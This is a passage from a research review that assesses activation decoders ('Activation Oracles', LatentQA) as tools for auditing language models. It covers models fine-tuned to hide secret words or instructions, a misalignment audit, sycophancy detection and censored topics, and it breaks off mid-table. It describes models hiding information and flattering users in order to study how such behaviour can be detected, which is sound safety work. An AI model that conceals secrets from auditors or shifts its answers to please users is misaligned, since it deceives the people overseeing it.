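However, a hypothesis earns a 3 if it names the subject and hints that something is off about the fine-tuning. The models still gave bad advice within their subject, so an agent that followed up the oracle's hint about medicine with a few medical questions might have noticed the problem. The scores may therefore partly reflect how the agent used its questions.

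The ordinary chat also makes the audit harder. Without it, agents that could read the traces identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that couldn't. Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting, and found that mixing in other data removes most of them. Karvonen and colleagues note that the training data for the secret-word and gender models is 90% general chat for this reason. These safeguards make the results more credible, but each model still has only one unusual feature, whereas commercial fine-tuning changes many things at once.

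### How far each test is from training

The table compares each test with the pairs its decoder trained on, which are LatentQA for the persona tests and the full Activation Oracle mixture for the rest.

| Test | Property | Question form | Answer form | Source of activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen personas | Close: persona questions with other names | Close: short open questions about the assistant | Close: a phrase or sentence | Close: a user's message after a hidden instruction |
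| Held-out classification | Mixed: gender is familiar, the language of a text is new | Same: yes/no | Same: "Yes" or "No" | Same: one activation near the end of a short text |
| Secret word | New: a word learned in fine-tuning and never stated | Fairly close: a request for information about the text | New: one particular word | New: a fine-tuned model |
| Side constraint | Close: an instruction the assistant follows | Close, but asks for the exact words | Partly new: a short exact phrase | New: a fine-tuned model reading encoded text |
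| User's gender | Partly familiar: gender, but of the user and not of someone in a text | New: a choice between two named options | New: "Male" or "Female" | New: a fine-tuned model |
| Misalignment audit | New: what fine-tuning changed | Fairly close: an open request for a description | Fairly close: free text | Very new: differences between two models |

The side constraint test is much closer to training than its name suggests. The activations came from a new model, but "What does the extra hidden instruction say exactly, word for word?" is nearly a LatentQA question, since every LatentQA conversation contains an instruction and many of the questions are about it. Unsurprisingly, an oracle trained only on LatentQA questions already came close to the best interpretability methods on this test.

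### Help with the question and the answer

For each secret-keeping task, Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions by hand and kept the one that worked better on a separate set of prompts. Choosing between only two questions probably doesn't inflate the scores much. But choosing a question this way requires cases with known answers, as does trying out different tokens, and an auditor looking for a real secret has no such cases.

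The wording of the question put to the oracle can matter a great deal. Jo (2026) found this in a small experiment with the released oracle for Qwen3-8B, reported in *Committed Before Reasoning*. Jo asked the target model whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. Driving is right, because the car has to be there. Jo took the activations from the words that state the recommendation in 16 of the responses that recommended walking, and gave them to the oracle with three different questions.

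| Question to the oracle | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| "What answer is this model going to give?" | 2 of 16 |
| "What is the model recommending?" | 7 of 16 |
| "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" | 11 of 16 |

The activations were the same for each question and came from the words that give the answer, so missing information probably doesn't explain the 2 out of 16. Jo conjectures that open questions about a coming answer lie outside the oracle's training, while a choice between two options is close to it. This can't be the whole explanation, since the second question is also open and the oracle did much better on it than on the first. The third question also had the advantage of listing the possible answers, but its wording didn't favour the correct one, since on activations from unrelated texts it produced "drive" in 19 of 23 clear answers.

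Bauer and colleagues also found that the wording of a yes/no question changes an oracle's accuracy. Wording had much less effect on how well the oracle ranked positive cases above negative ones, so it may mostly shift the threshold between "Yes" and "No".

Accuracy was also higher on all four oracles when Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp scored the 20 possible secret words directly instead of using free text, and in the best case it more than doubled. But someone auditing an unfamiliar model rarely has a list of 20 words that includes the right one.

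In several tests, other language models tidied up or interpreted the oracle's answers. GPT-4.1 shortened the replies about the side constraint, but it saw only the replies and not the correct constraint, so it could not add a missing fact. It is unclear how much of the 59% depends on this step. GPT-4o could contribute more in the persona test because it had the list of names and could turn "radioactivity" into Marie Curie. The GPT-5 agent in the audit had the most freedom because it could question the target model directly, so its scores measure the oracle and the agent together.

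### New content and new kinds of question

These results are good evidence that decoders can handle new content. A decoder trained on thousands of personas can describe a new one, and an oracle trained to report instructions can often report one that was not in its training data.

The results on fine-tuned models are more surprising, because every training activation came from an unmodified model. One explanation may be that fine-tuning a model to hint at "moon" changes its activations in much the same way as instructing it to do so. The oracle's training would then cover this case, since it included many activations shaped by instructions. Cywiński and colleagues provide some indirect support, finding that original models with the secret in their prompt scored about as well as the fine-tuned ones on tests of whether a model uses its secret. Similar behaviour doesn't guarantee similar activations,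 but one could examine the explanation more directly by giving the oracle activations from both kinds of model and comparing its answers.

There is much less evidence on new kinds of question. None of the six tests requires the decoder to report a step in the target model's reasoning, the cause of its behaviour or the model's confidence, which are among the largest gaps in the training pairs. The question about a text's language concerns a new property but has the familiar yes/no form. The audit's activations differ most from those in training, but its question is an ordinary request to describe a text.

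We also can't rank the tests by their distance from training and check whether the scores fall, because some tests are harder than others. The gender question has two possible answers and the secret word has thousands, so the scores of 97% and 21% would differ even if training had prepared the oracle equally well for both. A better experiment would keep the activations fixed and change only the kind of question. For example, with a model that hides the word "moon", one could ask what the assistant is hinting at, which resembles the training questions, and then ask why it won't name the word, which is unlike them. Jo's three questions come closest to this design, but they all ask for the same fact.

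## Checks on whether the answer came from the activation

One of the best results on untrained questions comes from a test of general knowledge. Pan and colleagues ran the target model on short texts that mention a country, dish, athlete, product or star, then asked their decoder for a fact about that subject, such as the country's currency. Averaged over six such relations, the decoder was right about 70% of the time, compared with about 38% for linear probes and 32% for Patchscopes. The LatentQA training data contained no task of this kind. Its extractive items train the decoder to report information from a text, but the texts in the published examples of this test don't contain the answer.

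One of the texts is "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin", and the correct answer is the New Zealand dollar. The decoder could reach this answer in two ways. The target model may have recalled the currency while reading the text, in which case the decoder could extract "dollar" from the activations. Or the decoder could recover the words "New Zealand" and supply the currency from its own knowledge.

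Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) raise and test this objection in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They call information privileged if one can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model.

The comparison with probes doesn't resolve the objection. A probe has to learn which currency goes with which country from examples, and the dataset has only 128 for currencies and 36 for dishes. The decoder's weights already encoded these facts before it was trained as a decoder, so the 32-point gap may mostly reflect its general knowledge.

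### Answering from the text alone

Li and colleagues repeated the test with two target models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct. For each, they trained a decoder on LatentQA, using the original code with few changes, and averaged its accuracy over activations from layers 1 to 15. As a text-only baseline, they gave the same language model, without any decoder training, the input text and the question but no activation. They counted an answer from either the decoder or the baseline as correct if the right word appeared in the first 20 tokens.

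| Fact asked for | Examples | Llama: decoder | Llama: text only | Ministral: decoder | Ministral: text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 128 | 79% | 82% | 77% | 85% |
| Country a dish comes from | 36 | 45% | 58% | 48% | 45% |
| Position an athlete plays | 1,344 | 66% | 59% | 59% | 57% |
| Sport an athlete plays | 1,088 | 84% | 76% | 78% | 83% |
| Company behind a product | 864 | 67% | 67% | 67% | 68% |
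| Constellation of a star | 176 | 41% | 43% | 39% | 67% |
| Average | | 64% | 64% | 61% | 68% |

On average, the text-only baseline did as well as the decoder on Llama and better on Ministral. A decoder can therefore get a high score on this test using only information that is also in the text.

The decoder did have a significant lead over the baseline on both athlete questions with Llama. It may have picked up information about the athletes that the target model added to the activation as it read. Answer length may also explain the lead. An ordinary chat model tends to write long replies, so the right word may come after the twentieth token, whereas LatentQA training teaches a decoder to answer briefly. Rerunning the baseline with a higher token limit would help separate the two explanations.

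The decoder must have got "New Zealand" from the activations, because nobody gave it the text. We don't know whether it also got "dollar" from them.

### Recovering the text

Li and colleagues measured how much of the input text a decoder could recover from activations by training separate models, called inverters, solely to reconstruct that text. They trained the inverters on 8.8 million passages from the public MS MARCO collection and tested them on the texts about countries, athletes and other subjects, which the inverters had not seen.

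The text reconstructed from the activations of all tokens at layer 15 of Llama matched the original almost word for word. It scored 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences two texts share. With only the last token's activation, the best inverter scored 13. It turned "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" into "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005", keeping the structure and date but getting the name wrong.

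They then gave the reconstructed texts to an ordinary Llama model and asked it the same questions. With reconstructions from all activations, its average accuracy was 64%, the same as the decoder's. With reconstructions from a single activation, it was about 30% at best. When both methods used a single layer, the LatentQA decoder was still more accurate than inversion on athletes' positions (68% against 58%) and sports (83% against 76%), although Li and colleagues write that inversion always beats the decoding methods in that setting.

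An inverter shows that the text can be recovered from the activation, but a decoder might not answer by recovering it. Some of the decoder's answers are more direct evidence that it does. For the coin text, it replied in one run, "The official currency of New Zealand is the New Zealand fifty-cent coin." If it had extracted the target model's memory of the currency, we wouldn't expect it to name a coin. Asked for a country in connection with another text, it began its answer with "the battalion that conceded Pho Lai to the VPA", which is almost exactly what the target model had read. These are a few printed examples, so we can't tell from them how often the decoder does this.

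*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) describes a method that makes text recovery an explicit step. An inverter reconstructs the text from the last token's activation without access to the question, and a separate model answers the question from the reconstruction alone. A user can then check which words in the reconstruction support the answer. But the answering model can still add facts that aren't in the reconstruction. Training an inverter to reproduce the input also does little to make it output anything the target model inferred from that input.

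Results on the factual test also depend on whether the decoder is a copy of the target model. When Li and colleagues trained a Ministral decoder on Llama's activations, it adequately answered LatentQA's own questions about how an assistant would express itself, but its accuracy on the six factual relations averaged about 8%. For a text about paella, it answered that "the dish" comes from Japan. It had apparently extracted that the text was about food, but not which food, and then guessed a country. The training pairs were the same, so the decoder answered familiar kinds of questions adequately but failed on unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues caution that better training might have fixed this.

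### PersonaQA

A fairer test needs facts that the target model has learned and the decoder hasn't. Li and colleagues therefore invented 72 people, each with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music. They fine-tuned target models on 500 short biographies and interviews per person. Their dataset, PersonaQA, has three versions.

| Version | Example | What a decoder could guess |
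|---|---|---|
| PersonaQA | Mohammad Aziz is from Pakistan and likes biryani and cricket | Many attributes, from the name |
| PersonaQA-Shuffled | Mohammad Aziz is from France and likes Argentine barbecue and skiing | Only attributes that are common in the whole set |
| PersonaQA-Fantasy | Gravos Brixuna is from Veloria and likes zephyrball | Nothing |

In the test, the target model reads only "My name is Mohammad Aziz", and the decoder has to give his country or favourite sport. In the original version, a decoder that recovers the name can guess Pakistan and be right. Shuffling the attributes among the people makes that guess usually wrong. A decoder that then correctly answers "France" has either extracted the answer from the target model's activations or made a lucky guess.

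On the original version, the decoder trained on LatentQA averaged 33% accuracy over the six attributes, including 72% on countries, while the text-only baseline averaged 15%. On the shuffled version, the decoder's average fell to 3.5%, compared with 1.2% for the baseline, and it wasn't significantly better than the baseline on any attribute. With only 72 people per attribute, the test could have missed a small gain. On the fantasy version, the decoder got every question wrong, even though the target model correctly completed sentences such as "Gravos Brixuna is from" 50% to 92% of the time, depending on the attribute.

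Li and colleagues compared the decoder's answers about the shuffled people with those people's original attributes, which this target model had never learned. On countries, 94% of the answers matched, compared with 72% for the target model that had learned those countries. The decoder was recovering each person's name and giving the country that name suggests. The higher match rate is hard to explain if the decoder was drawing on what the target model had learned.

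The zeros on the fantasy version are weaker evidence because a correct answer requires the decoder to write a word it has never seen, such as "zephyrball". It could fail even if the activations clearly linked the person to that sport. Karvonen and colleagues chose the shuffled version for their own test partly because its vocabulary is familiar to language models.

The shuffled version also has a weakness, because some answers are common enough to guess. Patchscopes produces one answer for each layer of the decoder and counts as correct if any of them is right. On the shuffled version, it found 24% of favourite sports and 27% of board games. When Li and colleagues gave a text-only model the same number of attempts, it found 19% of each.

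### Whether the activations contain the facts

A decoder can also fail on PersonaQA because the target model doesn't represent a man's favourite sport when it processes his name. To test this, Li and colleagues used a larger fantasy set with 200 people and at most ten possible values for each attribute. They trained linear probes on the activations for 160 people and tested them on the other 40. The probes' average accuracy was 25%, while guessing among ten equally common values would give 10%.

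The target model correctly completed sentences about the favourite food of people in this set 91% of the time and about their favourite sport 97% of the time. The probes got 38% and 25%. So either most of this knowledge was absent from the activation at the end of "My name is…", or it was there in a form the probes couldn't use.

Another method might score higher than 25%. The probes had 160 training examples with 4,096 numbers each, they used one token at one layer, and the optimiser ran for only five iterations. With 40 people in the test, each attribute's score also has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

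Li and colleagues next fine-tuned the decoder on the fantasy world before giving it the LatentQA training. Its accuracy rose from zero to 24%. But it scored 27% when they applied it to an ordinary Llama model that had never learned anything about the fantasy world, and so couldn't have supplied the answers. They conclude that the decoder was using its own knowledge of the people. If the decoder's training left out these people, as in the comparison with the probes, it may instead have learned the ten possible values and guessed the common ones.

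### The Activation Oracle version

The original PersonaQA is not public, so Karvonen and colleagues built their own shuffled version with guidance from its creators. Their version has 100 people and 50,000 training texts. The oracles received all the activations from a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva" and then a question about one of that person's attributes.

On the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained decoder to about 14% for an oracle trained on the full mixture. With Claude Haiku 3.5, accuracy was about 35% regardless of the training mixture. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that the oracles extract some signal about facts that exist only in the target model's weights.

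If the test asked about each of the six attributes once per person, it had 600 questions, and the standard error of a 14% score is about 1.4 points, so the gain is unlikely to be luck. But some of it could come from better guessing. If 30 of the 100 people liked football, an oracle that always answered "football" would get 30% on sports, which alone would add 5 points to the average over six attributes. An untrained decoder might miss these points because it doesn't answer in the expected form. Karvonen and colleagues say that many values occur only three to five times, which limits such guessing, but they don't report how often a trained oracle is right without the activations.

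Shuffling can also leave a stereotype in place when several people share it. In the paper's example, a man called Ahmed Hassan likes Arabic pop both before and after the shuffle. Such repeats should be rare for values that occur only a few times.

This test is hard to interpret mainly because nobody knows how high an oracle could score on it. There are too few examples of each value to train a probe. The fine-tuned target models correctly answer more than 80% of open questions about the people, but only about 55% of yes/no questions such as "Is Maria Silva's favorite sport hockey?", where guessing would score 50%. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the activations may not robustly represent the facts. A model that learned to write "hockey" in the middle of a biography may not represent hockey whenever it reads the name. If so, 14% could be close to the limit, and more varied training pairs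 would not help much.

Surprisingly, the oracles for Llama and Qwen did better on the yes/no questions than the target models. Karvonen and colleagues take this as a sign that an oracle may access information that the target model does not use well. The comparison is worth repeating before relying on it, given the suspected bug in the code for these questions.

The two PersonaQA results are compatible, because they involve different decoders, target models and invented people. Li's decoder is most like the oracle trained only on system-prompt questions, which also did poorly on Qwen. PersonaQA tests where a decoder's answer comes from, but not whether anyone would need a decoder to get it, since a user can ask the fine-tuned model about Maria Silva and usually get the right answer. So neither dataset contains privileged information by the strict definition.

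### How training can reward text recovery

When one target model processes a text *x*, the activations *h* are fully determined by *x*. They can't contain more information about the labelled answer *a* than the text does, so for any question *q*

$$H(a \mid x, q) \le H(a \mid h, q)$$

The entropy *H* is the part of the loss that no decoder can remove. It follows that a decoder that recovered the whole text and reasoned perfectly about it would do at least as well in training as one that relied on anything else in the activations. (For LatentQA items with a masked instruction, *x* includes the instruction, which is much harder to recover.)

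In one Activation Oracle training item, the target model reads "The city of Paris is in Italy", the question is whether the statement is true, and the labelled answer is "No". A decoder could extract the target model's judgement of the statement, if there is one, or it could recover the sentence and apply the decoder's own knowledge of geography. Both strategies give the same loss when the target model is right. When the target model is wrong about a fact, only the second strategy matches the label. So this kind of training may favour text recovery, and half of the context-prediction items require it.

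The inverter results suggest that the large share of single activations in the classification items only partly reduces this risk. A reconstruction from one activation usually loses the name of a stadium or a person, but may keep enough for a decoder to judge whether a review is negative or a headline is about sport.

The factual test would also mean something different for an Activation Oracle, because its classification training data include relations from the dataset that Li and colleagues used for their six questions. A good score on currencies or constellations would show that the oracle can answer an open version of a yes/no question it was trained on.

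### What the three checks rule out

A text-only baseline, a run without the activation and a probe on the same activations test different explanations of a decoder's score.

| Check | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only baseline: a model reads the input text and the question | Text recovery, if the decoder does clearly better | Whether the decoder used the text or the target model's conclusion, if the scores are similar |
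| No-activation run: the decoder receives the question alone, or with an activation from an unrelated text | The language prior, if the decoder does clearly better with the right activation | Whether the activation supplied anything beyond the words of the text |
| Probe on the same activations | Missing information, if the probe succeeds where the decoder fails | Whether the information is absent or just hard to extract, if both fail |

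The text-only model should have the same general knowledge as the decoder and the same practice giving short answers. Otherwise, a difference in their scores may have nothing to do with activations, which is why the decoder's lead on athletes is hard to interpret.

The no-activation run matters because a question can push the decoder towards an answer. In another experiment with the coin text, Li and colleagues put a wrong currency into the question. When the wording only suggested the forint, the decoder answered with the New Zealand dollar instead. When the wording strongly asserted a wrong answer, the decoder answered that the currency was "indeed the Shekel". Anyone who asks a leading question should therefore ask it again with unrelated activations and see whether the answer changes.

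We can attribute an error to the training pairs only if we have evidence that the activations contained the answer. A successful probe can provide that evidence, but the decoder may still have failed for another reason, such as an unfamiliar layer. There is no such probe for PersonaQA-Shuffled, so we can't determine from the low scores how much gaps in training hurt the oracles' performance.

A stronger check keeps the text the same and changes the target model. If the answers change with the model, neither the text nor the language prior can explain the difference. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such a test, using three fine-tuned versions of each original model, each hinting at a different secret word. All three versions processed the same user message, and the descriptions named the version's own secret word at 12% to 25% of the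 message's token positions. The system that wrote the descriptions had been trained only on the original model.

That system learned by reconstructing activations, not from question–answer pairs, so the result doesn't transfer directly to LatentQA decoders. For Activation Oracles, the secret-word results support the same conclusion, because the prompts never contain the word. One could test this directly with PersonaQA by shuffling the attributes twice and fine-tuning a copy of the same model on each version, so that one copy learns that Mohammad Aziz is from France and the other that he is from Brazil. If both copies were then given the prompt "My name is Mohammad Aziz", a decoder that gave the right country for each could only have got it from the activations.

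## Trials on reasoning and safety questions

An auditor usually has a single model working on an ordinary problem, rather than two copies that differ by one planted fact, and wants to know what the model is unsure about or whether it agreed with the user just to please them. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda put questions like these to the Activation Oracle released for Qwen3-32B. They wanted realistic settings because Karvonen and colleagues had mostly tested unfamiliar questions on models fine-tuned to contain something for the oracle to find. Their forum post, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, gives the details, and their ICML 2026 paper, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, gives their final interpretation of the results.

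The trials used the released oracle without further training. The activations came from halfway through the target model, a depth that the oracle's training had covered. The questions were new to the oracle, and so was the text, which was usually the target model's own written reasoning.

### Vague and invented answers

Jakkli and colleagues took activations from 33 pieces of reasoning on geometry, physics, logic and similar subjects. They asked the decoder whether the model was missing information, was uncertain or was considering alternatives. Claude Opus judged 38 of the 77 answers (49.4%) to be vague or generic.

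In one case, the target model had just finished a long sum and decided that its answer was right. The oracle described the model as uncertain about "the accuracy of its initial calculation". That description would fit almost any sum, but it was roughly true here, because the model went on to propose a quick check. At some points in a calculation, there may be little more to report.

The 49.4% is based on 77 answers, so sampling error alone gives it a margin of about 11 points either way. The use of Claude as the judge is a bigger concern, because Bauer and colleagues warn in the forum version of their work that Claude is bad at judging vagueness and that their own vagueness score might not be very useful.

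Some of the vagueness may come from the questions. Several ended with an instruction to "say not sure" if the answer was no. An oracle that detected a confident model was therefore supposed to reply "not sure", which sounds as if the oracle itself is unsure. One printed answer, "The assistant is not sure if it is missing any information", looks like a confused attempt to follow this instruction. Vague labels in LatentQA could also contribute, but a study of one trained oracle can't separate these causes.

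The invented answers are easier to recognise. When the target model was counting arrangements of plates around a table, the oracle's answer described arrangements of the letters in "BANANA", a standard textbook exercise on arrangements with repeated items. The oracle had apparently recovered the kind of problem and filled in a typical example. On a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, it mentioned fish in a pond and eggs laid by hens, which matched the puzzle in little more than that someone was counting things. Jakkli and colleagues did not count such inventions, and they selected the examples they published.

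### Detecting sycophancy

The sycophancy test used Scruples, a collection of everyday moral dilemmas. Qwen3-32B reliably changed its verdict from A to B on about 200 prompts when the user hinted at a preference. The test set had ten prompts with the hint and ten without. In the hinted cases, the model's reasoning supported B and never mentioned the user.

The oracle was scored by AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen sycophantic response above a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5. The oracle scored 0.60 with activations from the whole of the assistant's turn and showed little signal at most other positions. It scored 0.55 when asked which verdict was coming, using the tokens just before the response, and the post's summary gives this figure as the sycophancy score. A probe trained on the same activations scored 0.77, but it was tested on its own training examples.

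How much can twenty responses show? If the scores of the two groups come from the same distribution, the AUC has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{n_1+n_2+1}{12\,n_1 n_2}} = \sqrt{\frac{21}{1200}} \approx 0.13$$

An oracle that guessed would score between about 0.24 and 0.76 in 95% of such tests, so 0.60 is compatible with either no signal or a fairly good signal.

The probe result doesn't establish whether the activations contained the information. A classifier that receives thousands of numbers per example can separate twenty examples by memorising them. Every hinted response also defended B and every other response defended A, so the probe could have learned to detect the verdict instead of the sycophancy. The test also controls for text recovery less well than Jakkli and colleagues suggest, because the text defends different answers in the two groups, even though it never mentions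 the user.

Bauer and colleagues attribute the near-chance result largely to the oracle's habit of answering "No", which hid an AUC of 0.83 in their own Scruples test. However, Jakkli and colleagues also reported an AUC, which ought to be immune to a misplaced threshold. The explanation works if they computed it from the written answers. With only two possible scores per response, the AUC reduces to

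$$\text{AUC} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{hit rate} - \text{false-alarm rate})$$

and an oracle that always writes "No" gets exactly 0.5. The post doesn't specify the calculation. Still, the 0.83 on a similar test makes missing information an unlikely explanation for the whole failure.

### Arithmetic answers

In the next test, Qwen3-32B had to answer arithmetic problems without writing out any reasoning, and the oracle had to say what number it would give. The oracle received the activations of either the whole prompt or only the tokens that open the assistant's turn. In the four printed examples, the correct results were −8369, 909, 2408 and 138. When asked whether the model was about to produce a number, the oracle answered "the number 10" every time. It answered a second wording of the question with "value of 12" twice and "value of 123456789" once. According to the post, the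 oracle gave the same numbers even for 1 + 1.

The long sums are weak evidence, because the target model may not have worked them out. The post lists the correct results but not Qwen's answers. A language model also writes a long number in pieces, so just before it starts, its activations only need to determine the first piece.

The failure on 1 + 1 is more informative because neither missing information nor text recovery explains it. The target model can surely do the sum, and an oracle given the whole prompt's activations could have recovered the problem and solved it itself. Most likely, nothing in training resembled a question about an upcoming number, so the oracle defaulted to a constant answer, as Kang and colleagues found other networks do on unfamiliar inputs.

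Jakkli and colleagues note that the right number might have ranked high among the oracle's probable answers, but they did not test this. A decoder can hold information that it leaves out of its answer. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* describes oracles that could find a secret word but did not reveal it.

### Missing information

The cleanest experiment in the study uses 25 pairs of problems, each with a complete and an incomplete version. In one pair, the complete version gives a swimming pool's length and width, and the incomplete version gives only its floor area. Jakkli and colleagues picked 54 phrases from the target model's responses. These phrases, such as "That means we only need to", don't reveal whether anything is missing from the problem. They then asked the oracle about activations from those phrases under three conditions.

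| Prompt | Words at the tested position | Oracle reports missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | The model's own | 59% |
| Incomplete | The model's own | 78% |
| Incomplete | Copied from the response to the complete prompt | 57% |

The oracle gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 cases when the prompts differed but the words were identical (first and last rows). Changing the words while keeping the same kind of prompt (last two rows) changed the rate by 21 points. So the oracle's verdicts depended on the words at the tested position. It never correctly named the missing fact, though the post's summary counts one success in 54, and it reported a gap 59% of the time even when the prompt was complete.

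This result is less fragile than the sycophancy score. The verdict changed in one of 54 cases, so the 95% upper limit on how often the prompt affects the verdict is about 10% if the cases are independent. They are not fully independent, because they come from 25 problems.

The experiment doesn't show that the activations contained the answer. Attention could carry information about the missing width forward to "That means we only need to", but that information has no obvious use there, and nobody trained a probe on these phrases to check. Bauer and colleagues, who adapted the test for AObench, think the test may be impossible for oracles. If they are right, more training questions about uncertainty wouldn't help, although training an oracle to abstain could stop it from reporting gaps in complete problems.

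### Why the model is about to backtrack

Reasoning models often write "Wait" partway through their reasoning and revise a step. An oracle that could explain why would be useful to an auditor. Jakkli and colleagues tested whether an oracle could do this in the largest test in the study.

1. They had Qwen3-32B write 2,000 solutions to arithmetic problems. A language model flagged the turns where the reasoning changed course, and the researchers chose turns whose reason was not obvious from the preceding text. The experiment covers 2,300 turns.
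2. At each turn they took activations from the five tokens before it, from the first backtracking token and the full stop before it, or from both. In one example the five-token input was just "-4006."
3. They asked the oracle whether the model was missing information, was uncertain or was considering alternatives, and what exactly.
4. They scored each answer for correctness, for specificity, and for how easily someone could guess it from the tokens alone. About 230 answers, or 10%, were both correct and specific.
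5. They removed the answers that a language model could also give from the preceding text without activations. About 100 remained, close to 5%.

The last step discards an answer whenever the text alone would have been enough to produce it, even if the oracle did extract something from the target model's own processing. It also keeps lucky guesses, and Jakkli and colleagues did not run the oracle on activations from unrelated turns to estimate how many to expect.

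Two text-only baselines are harder to interpret. A language model given only the tokens at the turn got 0 of 181 cases right, and with the user's prompt added it got 51. According to the post, the oracle outperformed both baselines. But 51 of 181 is 28%, well above the oracle's 10%. The 181 cases were therefore probably ones that the oracle had mostly answered correctly, which would bias the comparison in its favour.

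The target model may also have had no specific reason to recheck its work, although the task assumes one. After "-4006." it wrote, "Wait, but let me verify the last step again." This could be a response to a specific doubt, or a habit from training that the model follows after most results. If it is a habit, the oracle cannot give a correct specific reason because none exists.

The short inputs probably hurt the oracle's performance as well. In the similar test by Bauer and colleagues, the original oracle answered better with longer inputs. It needed twenty activations to match Qwen3-8B answering the same question from the full text, and it did better than Qwen3-8B with fifty. Part of the 90% failure rate may therefore come from giving the oracle too few activations, which changing the training questions would not fix. Even with fifty activations, though, its answers were less than half right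 on average.

In a follow-up, Jakkli and colleagues took cases that the oracle had answered correctly and edited the earlier reasoning so that the model would backtrack for a different reason. They kept the tokens at the point of backtracking the same. Many edits stopped the model from backtracking, which left 15 usable cases. The oracle's answer changed to fit the new reason in eight cases, stayed the same in five, and changed to something wrong in two. All eight correct new answers repeated a keyword from just before the point of backtracking.

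In one problem, the model checks that 17 × 23 is 391. In the original version, it uses an algebraic identity, and the oracle's answer is that the model is exploring algebraic identities. In the edited version, it checks the last digit, and the oracle's answer is that the model is uncertain about the result "beyond the last digit". Both times the activations came from the tokens ". Wait,", so the language prior alone cannot explain the change in the answer, and the oracle must have extracted something from the activations. Text recovery can explain the change, because attention had brought words from the preceding sentence into those activations.

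The edits could hardly have shown more than this, because when a model doubts the step it has just written, the true reason for the doubt and the nearby keyword are the same words. A sharper test would place the mistake many sentences earlier, with no hint of it near the point where the doubt begins.

### Four options and fifteen questions

The oracle did much better on multiple-choice questions. A language model wrote one for each of 15 backtracking points, with four plausible descriptions of what the target model was doing. The oracle chose correctly 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a language model that saw only the tokens at that point, such as ". Wait".

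These percentages correspond to 10 and 7 correct answers. For a proportion *p̂* from *n* questions, the Wilson interval is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Ten out of 15 gives an interval from 42% to 85%, and seven out of 15 gives one from 25% to 70%.

The oracle did better than random guessing, which would get ten or more of these four-option questions right less than once in a thousand attempts. Its lead over the text-only model is not statistically significant. Even if the oracle got all seven of that model's correct answers right, plus three more, which is the most favourable case for the oracle, a two-sided sign test on the three differing questions gives *p* = 0.25. Detecting a real gap of 20 percentage points four times out of five would require roughly 100 questions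 for each method.

The oracle scored 47%, nearly twice the 25% expected from guessing, even though a full stop and the word "Wait" contain almost no information about the problem. With so few questions, this could be luck, or the correct options may have sounded more plausible than the others. Running the oracle on the same questions without activations would show how often it can pick the correct option from the wording alone.

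The gap between the oracle's 66% on multiple-choice questions and 10% on open ones may partly reflect difficulty putting reasons into words. Options supply the vocabulary and leave no room for a vague reply. Jo's results on the walk-or-drive question, where naming the two options produced many more correct answers, lend this explanation some support. But the two backtracking tests differ in more than the form of the question. The open test used turns whose reason was hard to see in the text. In the printed multiple-choice example, the target model had just written a question about which of two results, 168 or 840, was correct, and the right option was that the model was uncertain between two conflicting results. An oracle could choose that option by recovering the previous sentence, which the text-only model never saw.

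Testing both forms of question on the same turns would help. If the oracle picked the right reason from activations but not from the text before the turn, and still gave poor open answers, the obvious remedy would be to train it on open questions about reasoning.

### Neighbouring words and weak steering

Jakkli and colleagues also asked the oracle to predict the tokens next to an activation, this time in written reasoning. They scored the predictions by F1, which combines the share of predicted tokens that are correct with the share of real tokens that were predicted. The oracle scored about 0.38 on following tokens and 0.45 on preceding ones, compared with 0.30 and 0.20 for a language model that saw the same tokens as text.

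Context prediction makes up 60% of the oracle's training items, so the task was familiar, though the text was less so. The oracle's lead was larger on preceding tokens, as expected from activations that carry earlier words forward. This also confirms that the oracle is good at recovering text, which makes its correct answers elsewhere harder to interpret.

The steering test is the one success that text recovery can't easily explain. To steer a model, researchers add a vector for some concept to its activations while it runs:

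$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\mathbf{v}_{\text{pirate}}$$

The coefficient α sets the strength. At 0.15, the target model's reply to a question about its day was almost identical to the normal one, and a language model given the reply detected no change, but the oracle described the target model as "contemplating the mysteries of the sea" and eager to explore new places. At 0.5, the target model answered the question with "Ahoy, matey!" At 1.0, it produced only a string of fours, and the oracle returned nothing.

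Since the reply contained nothing about the sea, the part of the answer about the sea probably came from the added vector. The questions, such as what the model was thinking about, were also fairly close to LatentQA's open questions about an assistant's character. Still, the test covered only one concept on one model, and a pirate is the sort of persona that decoders train on. The post doesn't report how often the oracle mentioned adventure or mischief when α was zero. A vector for an unlabelled habit, such as agreeing too readily, would be a harder and more useful test.

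Jakkli and colleagues connect this result with the traces described in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. If fine-tuning a model on a narrow subject adds a similar constant vector, then models with planted secrets may resemble steered models, and oracles would do well on them for the same reason. Ordinary reasoning about ice cubes adds no such vector. On this account, oracles score well on planted secrets because the signal in the activations is strong, so these scores are little evidence of how oracles handle unfamiliar questions.

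### Censored topics

Qwen models encode information about events that the Chinese government censors, but their answers often deny or avoid those events. Jakkli and colleagues hoped to use an oracle to recover the withheld information. They tested it with prompts about the persecution of Falun Gong, the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989 and the detention camps in Xinjiang, and counted how many of the oracle's three answers per topic detected the censorship.

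| Topic | Oracle with activations | Oracle without activations | Ordinary Qwen reading the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
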